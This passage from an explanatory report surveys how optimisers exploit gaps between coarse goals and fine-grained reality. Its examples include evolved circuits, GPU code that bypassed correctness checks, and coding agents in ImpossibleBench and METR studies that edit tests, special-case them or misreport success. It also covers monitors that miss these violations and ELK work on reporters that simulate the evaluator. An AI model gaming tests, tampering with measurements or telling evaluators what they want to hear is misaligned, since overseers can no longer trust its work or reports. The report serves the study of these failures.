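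Planning in the coarse model doesn't prevent loopholes by itself either. If the robot sees only "clear" and "not clear" but can still choose between "carry to bin" and "wash down drain", it will pick the drain because that takes less effort. The actions have to be coarse too. *Speeding Up Planning in Markov Decision Processes via Automatically Constructed Abstractions* (Isaza, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2008) uses coarse actions that are ready-made routines for getting from one cluster of states to a neighbouring one, and its bound has separate terms for coarsening the states and the actions. A floor robot whose only cleaning routine ended at the bin couldn't choose the drain, but someone would have to write or check that routine with the fine states in mind.

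### Leaving out something people care about

The bounds limit the damage if the errors are small. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when damage is certain. They describe the world by L attributes, such as health or wealth, and assume people want more of each. A robot's goal can include only some of these attributes. In this report's terms, τ keeps the attributes the goal includes and drops the others, so states in the same cell differ only in attributes the goal omits.

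The model represents limited resources as a constraint on the attributes as a whole. Once the robot has used up any slack, it can increase one attribute only by reducing another. It reduces the attributes left out of the goal, because doing so doesn't interfere with the goal. If the robot's changes to the world eventually settle down, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level.

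Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The sum of the squares of these four attributes can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none can fall below zero. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the goal because they are easier to measure.

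| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 |

The system does good at first, because revenue and engagement start low and increasing them requires little sacrifice. A designer who judged it by its early results would consider it a success. The system then passes the best point and continues until the total is lower than at the start.

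The main theorem gives the conditions under which such losses have no limit. One condition, *compactness*, requires that for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. The condition fails if the designer would always accept one unit of revenue for one unit of well-being and the system can always make that trade. The system could then trade forever without lowering utility. Diminishing returns usually rule this out, because each extra unit of revenue is worth less and requires giving up more well-being.

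The theorem also requires that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, the robot will eventually push utility down to any given level, however low, if that attribute's floor is low enough. Conversely, without compactness, there is some incomplete goal that a robot can pursue to the limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. The result doesn't depend on how the robot optimises. In the example above, the floor of zero keeps the total from falling below 14.14.

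The theorem and the 2ε limit are consistent. As the floor for an omitted attribute falls, the robot can reach worse states in the same cell, so ε grows. The theorem also gives a reason to expect the robot to move to those states, because neglecting one attribute frees resources for another.

Its least realistic assumption is that the robot pursues one fixed goal indefinitely. It also assumes that people value every omitted attribute and that the robot can always convert one attribute into another. Omitting an attribute that nobody cares about does no harm, which is another example of inherited value.

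Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer ways to avoid this result. One is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its starting level. Any improvement in its goal is then a real improvement, provided that the goal values the mentioned attributes correctly when the omitted ones are at those levels. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

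Alternatively, people can check the robot regularly and change its goal or switch it off. In the worst case, the robot could do enormous damage for a tiny gain before the first check, so the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. If the robot never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, they can do better by giving it a goal that mentions the attributes for which extra resources currently do the most good. In the example, these are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, at which point people should stop the robot.

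Combining the two methods gives the strongest guarantee. At each check, the goal includes the attributes where resources do the most and the least good, and the robot holds the others constant. This process converges to the best possible state.

These solutions work when people know what they care about but can't include it all in one goal. To choose the right attributes at each check, they need to see the current state and judge how much every attribute matters. An owner who has never thought about drains can't judge how much they matter, and would approve the robot's work at every check.

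### Which requirements survive when someone fills in the details

Software engineers have a similar problem when they turn a specification into a program. A specification usually leaves some choices open, and programmers settle them one by one, a process computer scientists call *refinement*. One description refines another if it permits only behaviour that the other permits. When the two use different vocabularies, a map like τ translates the detailed behaviour before the comparison.

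Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain why refining a system preserves some requirements but may break others. They treat a system as the set of all its possible runs. A *trace property* is a requirement that each run meets or fails by itself, such as "the system never writes to the network after reading a file". Refinement only removes runs, so if every run met the requirement before, every remaining run still does.

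Confidentiality, however, can be lost when a system is refined. Suppose a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no rule for which. Someone who sees a 1 can't conclude anything about the secret, because the system could have output 1 in any case. A programmer could refine this system by always choosing the third option. Every run of the new program was possible before, but now each one reveals the secret. No single run breaks the requirement, because confidentiality depends on which other runs are possible, and the programmer has removed the runs that hid the secret.

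Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of runs a *hyperproperty*. Another of their examples is a one-second limit on the average response time over all runs. Suppose 99 runs average 0.1 seconds and one takes 50 seconds. The overall average is about 0.6 seconds, so the system passes. A refinement that kept only the slow run would average 50 seconds and fail.

A summary value has the same weakness. "The floor ends up clear" is a trace property, so the robot meets it however it fills in the details. But "clear floors are worth 9.25 on average" describes the whole range of ways people clear floors. When the robot always uses the drain, it removes the runs that made the average high.

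Refinement is safe for exactly those requirements that removing runs cannot make false. These include all trace properties and some security policies, such as a rule that the system must look deterministic to ordinary users. An owner can therefore protect against the drain with a rule about each run, such as "all the dirt must end up in the bin". The rule will still hold whatever further choices the robot makes, but the owner has to think of it.

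One can also restrict the refinements. Mantel (2001) proposed refinement operators that preserve certain confidentiality requirements, which standard refinement generally does not. Quantilisation is a loose counterpart for agents, because it limits how far an agent can move from the usual mix of behaviour when filling in the details.

### Machine states that the design does not describe

The owner's model includes the drain, which it counts as "clear". But some states in the finer model have no counterpart in the coarse one. Computer security largely deals with such states, and Thomas Dullien gives a formal account of them.

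Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* starts with the machine that the programmers intended to build, described by a finite list of states and the permitted moves between them. The real program imitates this machine on a processor whose memory can be in vastly more states. Each intended state corresponds to a cell, which is the set of processor states that represent it. Many processor states represent no intended state, so the map from processor states to intended states is only partial.

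Some of these unmapped states are harmless steps on the way from one intended state to another. Dullien calls the rest *weird states*. A programming error or a hardware fault can put the processor in one. The program then keeps running its ordinary instructions on a state they were not written for, and an attacker who controls the input may be able to steer what happens next.

To succeed, an attacker who reaches a weird state must also violate a security property of the intended machine. Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each with a password, and returns a secret to anyone who gives the right password. Its security property is that nobody can obtain a secret with better odds than by guessing. Dullien compares a version that keeps the secrets in a simple array and searches all of it every time with a more efficient version that uses linked lists. An attacker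 who can flip a single bit of memory can break the linked-list version, but provably gains no advantage over guessing against the array version.

Both programs implement the same design, so inspecting the design wouldn't show which one is safe. They differ in what the processor can do after it leaves the states the design describes. Dullien considers unexploitable programs the exception when attackers have enough time to prepare, and argues that complexity favours the attacker.

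Unlike an attacker, an optimising agent has no interest in breaking the design as such. It will seek out a state the design doesn't describe only if its goal values that state highly or the state helps it reach another that scores well. But the designers have to decide how to value such states. If they leave τ undefined there, the agent can't evaluate its plans, and if they extend τ with a convenient rule, they may create another drain.

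## What have real optimisers done when their goal was coarser than their reach?

Since at least the 1990s, optimisers working with electronic hardware, simulators and ordinary software have relied on details that their goals left out. Only some of these cases are loopholes between levels. In others, the goal was wrong, or the optimiser got a good score by making the measurement inaccurate, as the floor robot would by covering its camera.

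### Evolved circuits

An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly scores a population of candidate designs and produces new ones by combining and randomly altering the best. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used one to design a circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small units that software can set to perform logical operations and connect to their neighbours. Thompson used 100 units, configured by 1,800 bits.

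The circuit had to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone, and its score depended only on how much its average output voltage differed between the two. Many people thought the task impossible. The chip had no clock or other timing parts, and a signal crosses one of its units in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the higher tone takes 100,000 nanoseconds.

After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit switched cleanly between 5 and 0 volts. Thompson then fixed the outputs of units at constant values to see which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and some of those had no wired path to the output. These units may have affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. According to the wiring diagram, fixing such a unit should change nothing, so the diagram was an unsound coarse model of this circuit. Such diagrams are sound for most circuits that engineers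 design, because engineers follow rules that keep the transistors behaving like logic gates, but the evolutionary algorithm had no such rules.

The circuit worked over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but made small errors at 23.5°C and 43°C. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another circuit from the final population was nearly perfect there.

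Thompson wanted to see what evolution could do with the physics of silicon, so the result was welcome. It would be a loophole between levels for a manufacturer who asked for a circuit that tells the tones apart and assumed the circuit would work on every chip and in every climate. Thompson proposed to close the loophole by scoring each design on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

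*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve a circuit of ten transistors that would oscillate steadily at 25 kilohertz without capacitors, the usual timing components. Random circuits almost never oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

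Some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They seem to have amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, with tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. The score was based on only 2 milliseconds of output, and the radio signals were stable for that long. The fault was mainly in the measurement, because a longer sample would have shown that the circuits didn't meet the goal. The goal was also at fault, because it gave credit for noise.

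Other circuits did reach the target frequency, but some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Layzell had earlier found circuits that worked only with an oscilloscope attached. Both dependencies are loopholes between levels for anyone who wants to use the circuit elsewhere. A more detailed model might not have revealed them in advance, since Layzell's oscillators failed to oscillate in a simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected in the real circuit.

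### Simulated creatures and evolved programs

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) published 32 anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, chosen from 90 submissions, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They call the collection a "greatest hits", so it can't show how common such faults are, but it shows how varied they are.

| What the researchers rewarded | What the algorithm produced | Fault |
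|---|---|---|
| Average speed over the ground for ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over | Loophole between levels |
| A program whose output is in sorted order | A program that always returned an empty list | Loophole between levels |
| Optical performance of a set of lenses | A design with one lens more than 20 metres thick | Loophole between levels |
| Fast swimming | Creatures that gained energy from calculation errors by twitching | Simulator error |
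| Low stress on a landing aircraft | A braking force so large that the computer recorded it as zero | Simulator error |
| Output close to the answers in a set of files | A program that deleted the files | Tampering with the measurement |

In the first three cases, the result really had the property the researchers rewarded. The falling creatures moved quickly, an empty list contains nothing out of order, and the lens design performed twice as well as the best earlier ones. The researchers rejected these results for reasons they hadn't thought to include in the score.

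The simulator errors are different because a simulator is itself a coarse model of physics, and its programmers test it on the movements they expect. In one case that Lehman and colleagues describe, a simulator of soft robots saved computing time by taking longer time steps for bodies with fewer parts. The algorithm produced very small bodies, whose lowest parts could sink into the ground during one long step before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed those parts out with a corrective force, and the energy this added made the creatures drift rapidly across the ground.

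If the goal was a body that could move in the real world, these creatures didn't meet it, and their score was as misleading as a photograph placed over a camera's lens. They also resemble Dullien's weird states, because a body partly inside solid ground corresponds to no state in the physics the programmers meant to simulate.

Researchers usually fixed such problems by changing the score or the simulator, but one fix was not always enough. A group of physicists used an algorithm to search for a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model to forbid this. The next result broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

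The same kind of search can also produce results that researchers like. One team looked for ways a six-legged robot could walk, and ran a separate search for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk if its feet never touched the ground, but the algorithm found a gait in which it turned over and walked on its elbows. Nobody objected, because the team wanted to know whether the robot could walk without using its feet.

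### Code for graphics processors

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system in which language models write and repeatedly improve code for GPUs, the processors that run most AI systems. The coarse goal was code that gave the same output as a reference program and ran faster. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times, but outsiders couldn't reproduce them. Sakana then admitted that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025), which in a number of cases let the generated code avoid the check for correctness.

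The system tampered with the measurement, which let it score well without the correct code that the goal required. On the real machine, a program could affect the memory that the evaluation used, but the designers had thought of each program only as a function that turns inputs into outputs.

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), a follow-up from the same company, Lange, Sun and colleagues examined the benchmark as well as the code. They ran a new version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard test of GPU code, and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded nearly 90 tasks they classed as flawed, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some programs had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

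"Fake" covers several faults here. One task is to multiply a diagonal matrix, in which every entry off the diagonal is zero, by an ordinary one. The reference program treats the diagonal matrix as a full grid of numbers. For a matrix with n rows, this takes n times as many multiplications as necessary, nearly all of them by zero. The generated code skips the zeros, gets the right answer and runs 51 times faster. The fault is in the goal rather than the code, because the goal was to beat a needlessly slow program.

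In other tasks, the correct output hardly varies with the input, so a program can pass without doing the full calculation. KernelBench also tested each task on only one input size. If the goal is "correct on the tested input", code that works only for that size meets it by exploiting a loophole between levels. If the goal is "correct on every input of this kind", the test failed to check it. *Kernel Contracts* (2026), a proposal for specifying such code precisely, takes the second view and attributes the problem to the measurement, which left out sizes the system hadn't seen.

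Developers now treat these faults as a normal risk. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, part of the guide to a similar system called AlphaEvolve, advises users to test winning programs on held-out data. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that new exploits appear after developers block the known ones, and are often harder to detect.

Most submissions, however, don't seem to use exploits. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat* examines three competitions to write fast GPU code, open to people and AI agents. Its checks classed 3.45% of 141,800 submissions as hacked, and 0.37% of the 40,998 made after the organisers built the checks into the competitions. These figures don't include any hacks the checks missed.

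### Agents that have to pass tests

Programmers check software with unit tests, short programs that compare the software's results with expected ones. "All the tests pass" is a coarse description of working software. An AI agent that writes code can usually also edit files, run commands and start other programs. It can therefore make all the tests pass by repairing the software correctly, by writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, or by changing the tests.

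In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered existing coding tasks so that an agent could pass the tests only by violating the written specification. In one version of each task, they changed the tests to contradict the specification, for example by requiring the answer 3 where the specification implies 2. In another, they kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. They instructed the agent to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if it found a faulty one.

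The benchmark has 349 tasks based on real software projects and 103 programming puzzles, each in both versions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the project tasks with a changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the project tasks with contradictory tests, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the puzzles with a changed answer.

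The models got these passes in different ways. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which is tampering with the measurement. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that recognised particular tests, gave different answers to the same question at different times, or produced objects that counted as equal to anything. In those cases, the original tests ran and passed. If the goal is "the tests pass", these are loopholes between levels. But the instructions described the goal in more detail than that, so the models were also disobeying them.

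These rates measure how often a model cheats when it would otherwise fail, not how often it cheats in ordinary work, where it can also pass honestly.

### What instructions change

Zhong and colleagues also varied the instructions and the agent's options. All the figures below are for tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Model and tasks | Passes before | Passes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, puzzles | 92% | 1% |
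| Stricter instructions | o3, puzzles | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, software projects | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, software projects | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5, software projects | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | o3, software projects | 49% | 12% |

The loosest instructions asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible. GPT-5 and o3 still passed more than 85% of the puzzles when the instructions no longer mentioned passing the tests, which suggests that the conflict between the two instructions wasn't the only reason the models cheated. The strictest instructions told the agent to stop and explain what was wrong.

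Letting the agent ask for a human made a larger difference on the software projects. Without that option, the agent had to keep working for a fixed number of turns while receiving reports of failed tests. Much of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3 therefore seems to have come from having no approved way to give up. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

Limiting access to the tests also worked. Hiding them cut passes on the impossible tasks almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access restored their performance on the solvable tasks and stopped them from editing the tests, but they could still use the other methods.

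METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had less success with instructions in 2025. It measured *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend and can involve any of the faults above. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results for one task. The model reward hacked in 80% of runs with the original instructions, and adding "Please do not cheat" didn't change the rate. The rate was 70% when METR asked the model not to reward hack, and 95% when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. These figures are all multiples of 5%, so they could come from as few as 20 runs, in which case the difference between 80% and 70% is only two runs.

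*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a small test of whether the model cheated because it had misunderstood the task. The experimenter added a note that the model wasn't allowed to copy the reference model and had to train its own, but it cheated as before. METR's additions mostly told the model what not to do, while the most effective changes in ImpossibleBench gave models something else to do. That could explain the different results, though the tasks were also different.

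### Newer models and the rates that matter

Rogero collects several high rates of reward hacking for models released in 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on another coding benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

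Whether a retrieved solution is a loophole depends on who set the task. A customer who only wants the bug fixed values a good repair the agent found online as much as one it wrote itself. But a benchmark's designers want to measure the agent's ability, so a copied solution is worthless to them.

Models have also gone far beyond the task's files. METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given. These attacks on the measurement show how wide an agent's reach can be, but a more detailed description of the coding task would not by itself have prevented them.

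Other figures are much lower. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models could hack 323 of 1,968 benchmark tasks, or 16%, when they had only the task description. The 16% is the share of tasks with a usable weakness, not how often models use one in normal runs. According to Rogero, the research organisation Transluce judged that nearly 2% of records of real coding sessions contained severe cases of agents misreporting their success or weakening checks on their work.

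Low rates may partly reflect missed cases. In ImpossibleBench, where every pass was known to be a violation, AI monitors caught 86–89% of violations on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the software projects. One monitor accepted a model's explanation that it had kept an outdated behaviour for "backward compatibility", though the task was to replace that behaviour.

Models often seem to know that nobody wants the shortcut, but knowing this has not always stopped them from taking it. In reasoning that OpenAI recorded during training, models described their own plans as a "hack" or a way to "fudge" the result. GPT-5 often used the option to ask for a human, which suggests that it could recognise a faulty task. The floor robot, by contrast, has no information about its owner's opinion of drains. However, another study in Rogero's survey found an explicit justification in 72% of reward hacking episodes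 and concluded that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

These cases show that optimisers use such gaps, but not how often more capable systems would. ImpossibleBench found that stronger models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Cursor also found more reward hacking in more capable models, except among GPT models. SpecBench found less reward hacking in more capable models.

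Greater capability could raise or lower the rate of reward hacking. A stronger model can complete more tasks honestly, so it needs fewer shortcuts, but it can also find more of them. The effect of task difficulty is also mixed. Results from one 2026 benchmark show that models that behave well on standard tasks may start to reward hack on harder versions. In ImpossibleBench, however, models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier, perhaps because even a shortcut requires some understanding of the software.

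## Can feedback tie an agent's goal to the concept people meant?

To set an agent's goal, feedback has to single out the intended concept from the others in the agent's model. Suppose the owner trains the floor robot by looking at a camera image after each cleaning and rewarding the robot if the floor looks clear. A capable robot could represent whether the floor is clear, and could also model the owner well enough to predict whether they will judge it clear. The owner wants the robot's goal to be a clear floor, but the reward depends on the owner's judgement.

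If the owner makes no mistakes during training, a robot that pursues a clear floor and a robot that pursues a favourable judgement earn exactly the same rewards. They behave differently only later, for example when they discover that they can put a photograph over the camera's lens.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), made this problem widely known. In its example, an AI protects a diamond in a building full of sensors and devices that it controls. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure then looks for actions whose predicted footage people like. Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. Such a plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper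 with the camera, and its predicted footage would look just as good.

To predict the footage correctly in such a case, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) means training the AI to report what it knows about things people can't observe. The designers add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the answers were honest, people could reject any plan for which the answer was no. The AI's plans would then depend on the diamond instead of the footage.

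The designers can train the reporter only on situations that people understand, such as ones where a weak AI runs the building and any tampering is obvious. Two very different reporters would pass this training.

The *direct translator* is a coarse-graining map that converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For example, the predictor might record what is at every point (x, y, z), while a person distinguishes only "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports which of these descriptions fits.

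The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person who saw them would believe. It gives the same answers as the translator whenever people are right. If people's answers in the training data include mistakes, the simulator fits the data better than the translator because it reproduces those mistakes.

### Better labels and simpler reporters

Christiano and colleagues tested training methods by having one side propose a method and the other look for any conceivable case in which it would fail. They first considered having a person run the building, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. A simulator of an ordinary observer would fail this test, but a simulator that checked for every trick a human operator could think of would pass. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

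They then considered using AI assistants to improve people's understanding. But the predictor might still learn things that scientists would need far more computing power to discover, even with such help. Finally, people could adopt whatever model of the world made the best predictions. In the worst case, that model would not include the concepts "diamond" or "robber", so people could predict the footage very well and still not know how to label it.

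This led them to *ontology identification*, the task of finding how the AI's model corresponds to the human one. ARC described learning this mapping as the core difficulty of ELK. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether it made up 5% or 50% of what remained to be solved. They found it useful to imagine people who think about solid objects and an AI that models atoms, but they didn't think such a clean mismatch was very likely. An AI might also use coarser concepts than people do, predicting events from principles about whole societies without modeling individuals. They worried most about "messy" mismatches, in which the AI's internal calculations are neither finer nor coarser versions of human concepts.

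Since both reporters can give perfect answers in training, the designers might instead penalise some feature of how the simulator works. A penalty on complexity might favour the translator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only definitions of the concepts in the questions. But the size of the simulator depends only on the human model, while the translator may have to grow as the predictor becomes finer. To count the people in a room, the translator might have to work up from fields to atoms, then to molecules, and then to solid bodies. If the predictor is fine enough, the penalty could favour the simulator.

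Penalising computing time seemed more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues found possible failures with this approach too, but they couldn't rule out a set of training questions hard enough to make honest translation the quicker method. ARC's *ELK prize results*, from a later competition, describe a proposal to reward reporters for being sensitive to what actually happens. If two worlds produce identical footage, but the diamond is safe in one and a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond in the other, the simulator must give the same answers in both.

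All this work concerns a "narrow" version of ELK, limited to clear questions with unambiguous answers, so even a complete solution would not settle whether a vault full of lonsdaleite contains diamond.

### Honesty and truthfulness

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises the problem using *causal influence diagrams*, which are networks of variables connected by arrows that show what influences what. Some variables describe the world, some are an agent's decisions, and some are *utilities*, which the agent tries to maximise. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

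One example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects these measurements, but nobody measures it. The developers can reward correct answers about temperature directly. Their diagram can't have an arrow from sunshine to the reward, because they don't observe sunshine.

An answer is *truthful* if it gives the variable's real value. It is *honest* if it gives the value the agent considers most likely. In symbols, y is an honest answer to a question about Y if, for every other possible value ŷ,

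$$P_{\text{agent}}(Y = y \mid \text{observations}) \ge P_{\text{agent}}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \text{observations})$$

A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes repeat their mistakes, and is then honest but not truthful. A referee who wrongly believes the linesmen have taken bribes, and so ignores their correct calls, can also be honest but wrong, though the cause is a faulty model rather than a lack of information. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, an agent's honest answers are exactly the true ones if it is capable enough and observes enough to determine the answer. It seems, then, that developers could make such agents honest by rewarding truth.

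### Two theorems about fallible evaluators

In practice, an evaluator rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. The consequences depend on what kind of mistakes the evaluator makes.

Suppose the floor robot has to report whether the floor is clear, and the owner's checks are wrong at random 10% of the time. A robot that knows the truth and reports it earns the reward 90% of the time. Saying the opposite would earn it only 10% of the time, so these mistakes give the robot no reason to lie. Now suppose the owner also misses dirt under the rug 80% of the time, and the robot can see that dirt. When dirt is there, "not clear" earns the reward 20% of the time and "clear" earns it 80% of the time.

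Friedl and colleagues call mistakes of this second sort *learnable*, meaning that the agent's best guess about the evaluator's answer, given what it observes, differs from its best guess about the truth. They call an agent *robustly capable* if it earns the highest possible expected reward in every situation considered. Their theorem states that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. This nearly follows from the definitions, since an agent that stayed honest about the rug would earn less reward than it could.

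The other theorem applies even when the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. Suppose a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. The engineer would still miss subtle faults in code written to deceive. An AI that learned to predict whether code is correct and an AI that learned to predict the engineer's label would behave identically in training but disagree about the deceptive code.

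The proof generalises this example. It compares a utility function that rewards the true answer with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. Both have the same optimal behaviour in every training situation, but they differ in at least one situation outside training. A training method that could produce any agent that behaves optimally in training could therefore produce the simulator. The theorem doesn't give a probability for this, so it rules out a guarantee of honesty without showing that honesty is unlikely.

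The theorem's main premise is that the training method doesn't favour one agent over another that performs equally well in training. Real training methods may do so, for example by favouring simpler networks, and the penalties that Christiano and colleagues considered were attempts to use this kind of bias. Developers can also look inside the network. The theorem therefore gives them a reason to use more than the agent's answers, but it doesn't show that any particular addition will work.

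Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of those variables, so they don't address mismatched ontologies. Feedback can fail to select the right concept even when the agent's model contains an exact copy of it, so a good translation would not be enough. If the models don't match, it may not even be clear what honesty requires. They ask what an honest answer would be when a question is about something that has no counterpart in the agent's model.

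### Feedback on what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré use a linear translation between feature sets to let a rich model stand in for a person's own. They also show how to learn from an evaluator who is mistaken. They start from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but evaluators watching a video believed it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. Someone who knew what the evaluators believed could still conclude that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball.

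Let λ list the features that an event really has, ε the features the evaluator believes it has, and R the worth of each feature to the evaluator. The real worth of the event and the evaluator's feedback are then

$$\text{worth} = \lambda \cdot R, \qquad \text{feedback} = \varepsilon \cdot R$$

For example, suppose the two features for the floor robot are whether the floor is clear and whether dirt went down the drain, each scored 1 if true and 0 if false.

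| Event | Real features (clear, drain) | Features the owner believes | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt in the bin | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 10 |
| Dirt on the floor, photograph over the lens | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 10 |
| Dirt down the drain, unseen | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 10 |
| Dirt on the floor, in view | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

A learner that took the feedback at face value would conclude that covering the lens is worth 10, while one that knew the owner's beliefs would conclude that a clear floor is worth 10 and that covering the lens is worth nothing, because the floor is still dirty.

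It still couldn't tell how much the drain matters. The owner never believes that the robot has used it, so any value would fit the feedback. Showing the owner one cleaning in which the dirt visibly goes down the drain would determine the value. If the owner rates that cleaning −5, the drain feature must be worth −15. Lang and Forré prove that the uncertainty disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator would believe had occurred after some observation.

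This approach avoids the premise of the impossibility theorem because it treats the evaluator's verdict as evidence about the goal, not as the goal itself. But it needs a model of the evaluator's beliefs, and the model's accuracy matters most where the evaluator is wrong. Designers have trouble foreseeing those cases.

### How far can a few clear cases stretch?

In *Implications of automated ontology identification*, Alex Flint and colleagues suppose that the problem has been solved and ask what would follow. They define an *automated ontology identifier* as an algorithm that learns a concept from a limited set of easy cases, never answers yes when the truth is no, and correctly answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

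Such an algorithm's new answers are certain to be right, so the designers can add them to the training data and run it again. If they can always find a predictor whose calculations contain what the next step needs, they can repeat this until the algorithm answers every case. A guarantee of extending a concept a little would then become a guarantee of extending it completely.

Flint and colleagues think this argument proves too much. People adjust their concepts to unfamiliar situations in ways that depend on what they want the concepts for. For example, the organisers of a paragliding event divided pilots into licensed and unlicensed, and had to decide where an experienced foreign pilot without a local licence belonged. An algorithm trained only on plain factual questions would have no information about such purposes.

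In another of their examples, a robot surgeon turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. Mirroring a diamond, by contrast, wouldn't bother its owner. An algorithm that learned "healthy" from ordinary dogs would need to distinguish mirroring a dog from turning it around, which is harmless.

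Readers raised several objections to the argument. One reader pointed out that an algorithm can improve endlessly and still leave most cases unanswered. An algorithm that classified essays up to a certain length could handle slightly longer ones that end in a blank space by deleting the space. Each round would add only essays with one more blank at the end, so the process would never reach a difficult essay. Flint accepted that the argument may need a stronger condition, such as requiring each round to solve a certain percentage of the remaining cases.

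Others objected that repetition can't create information, so everything the process learns must already be in the original data. Flint agreed, but replied that the rounds might be steps in extracting that information, and that what matters is how much of it the data contain. A related suggestion was to let confidence fall as the algorithm moves further from the easy cases. This probabilistic version avoids the paradox by giving up the perfect guarantee. If each round's answers were 99% reliable given that the previous ones were right, a chain of 100 rounds would have only a 37% chance of containing no error.

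Several readers also argued that the algorithm doesn't have to settle every case. It could return "ambiguous" when somebody grinds the diamond to dust, and a planner could keep to plans in which the diamond is clearly safe. This is a good defence of the narrow version of ELK. Flint replies that knowing when to return "ambiguous" also requires knowledge of people's values. The mirrored dog supports this, because a person who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would consider it a clear case of a healthy dog.

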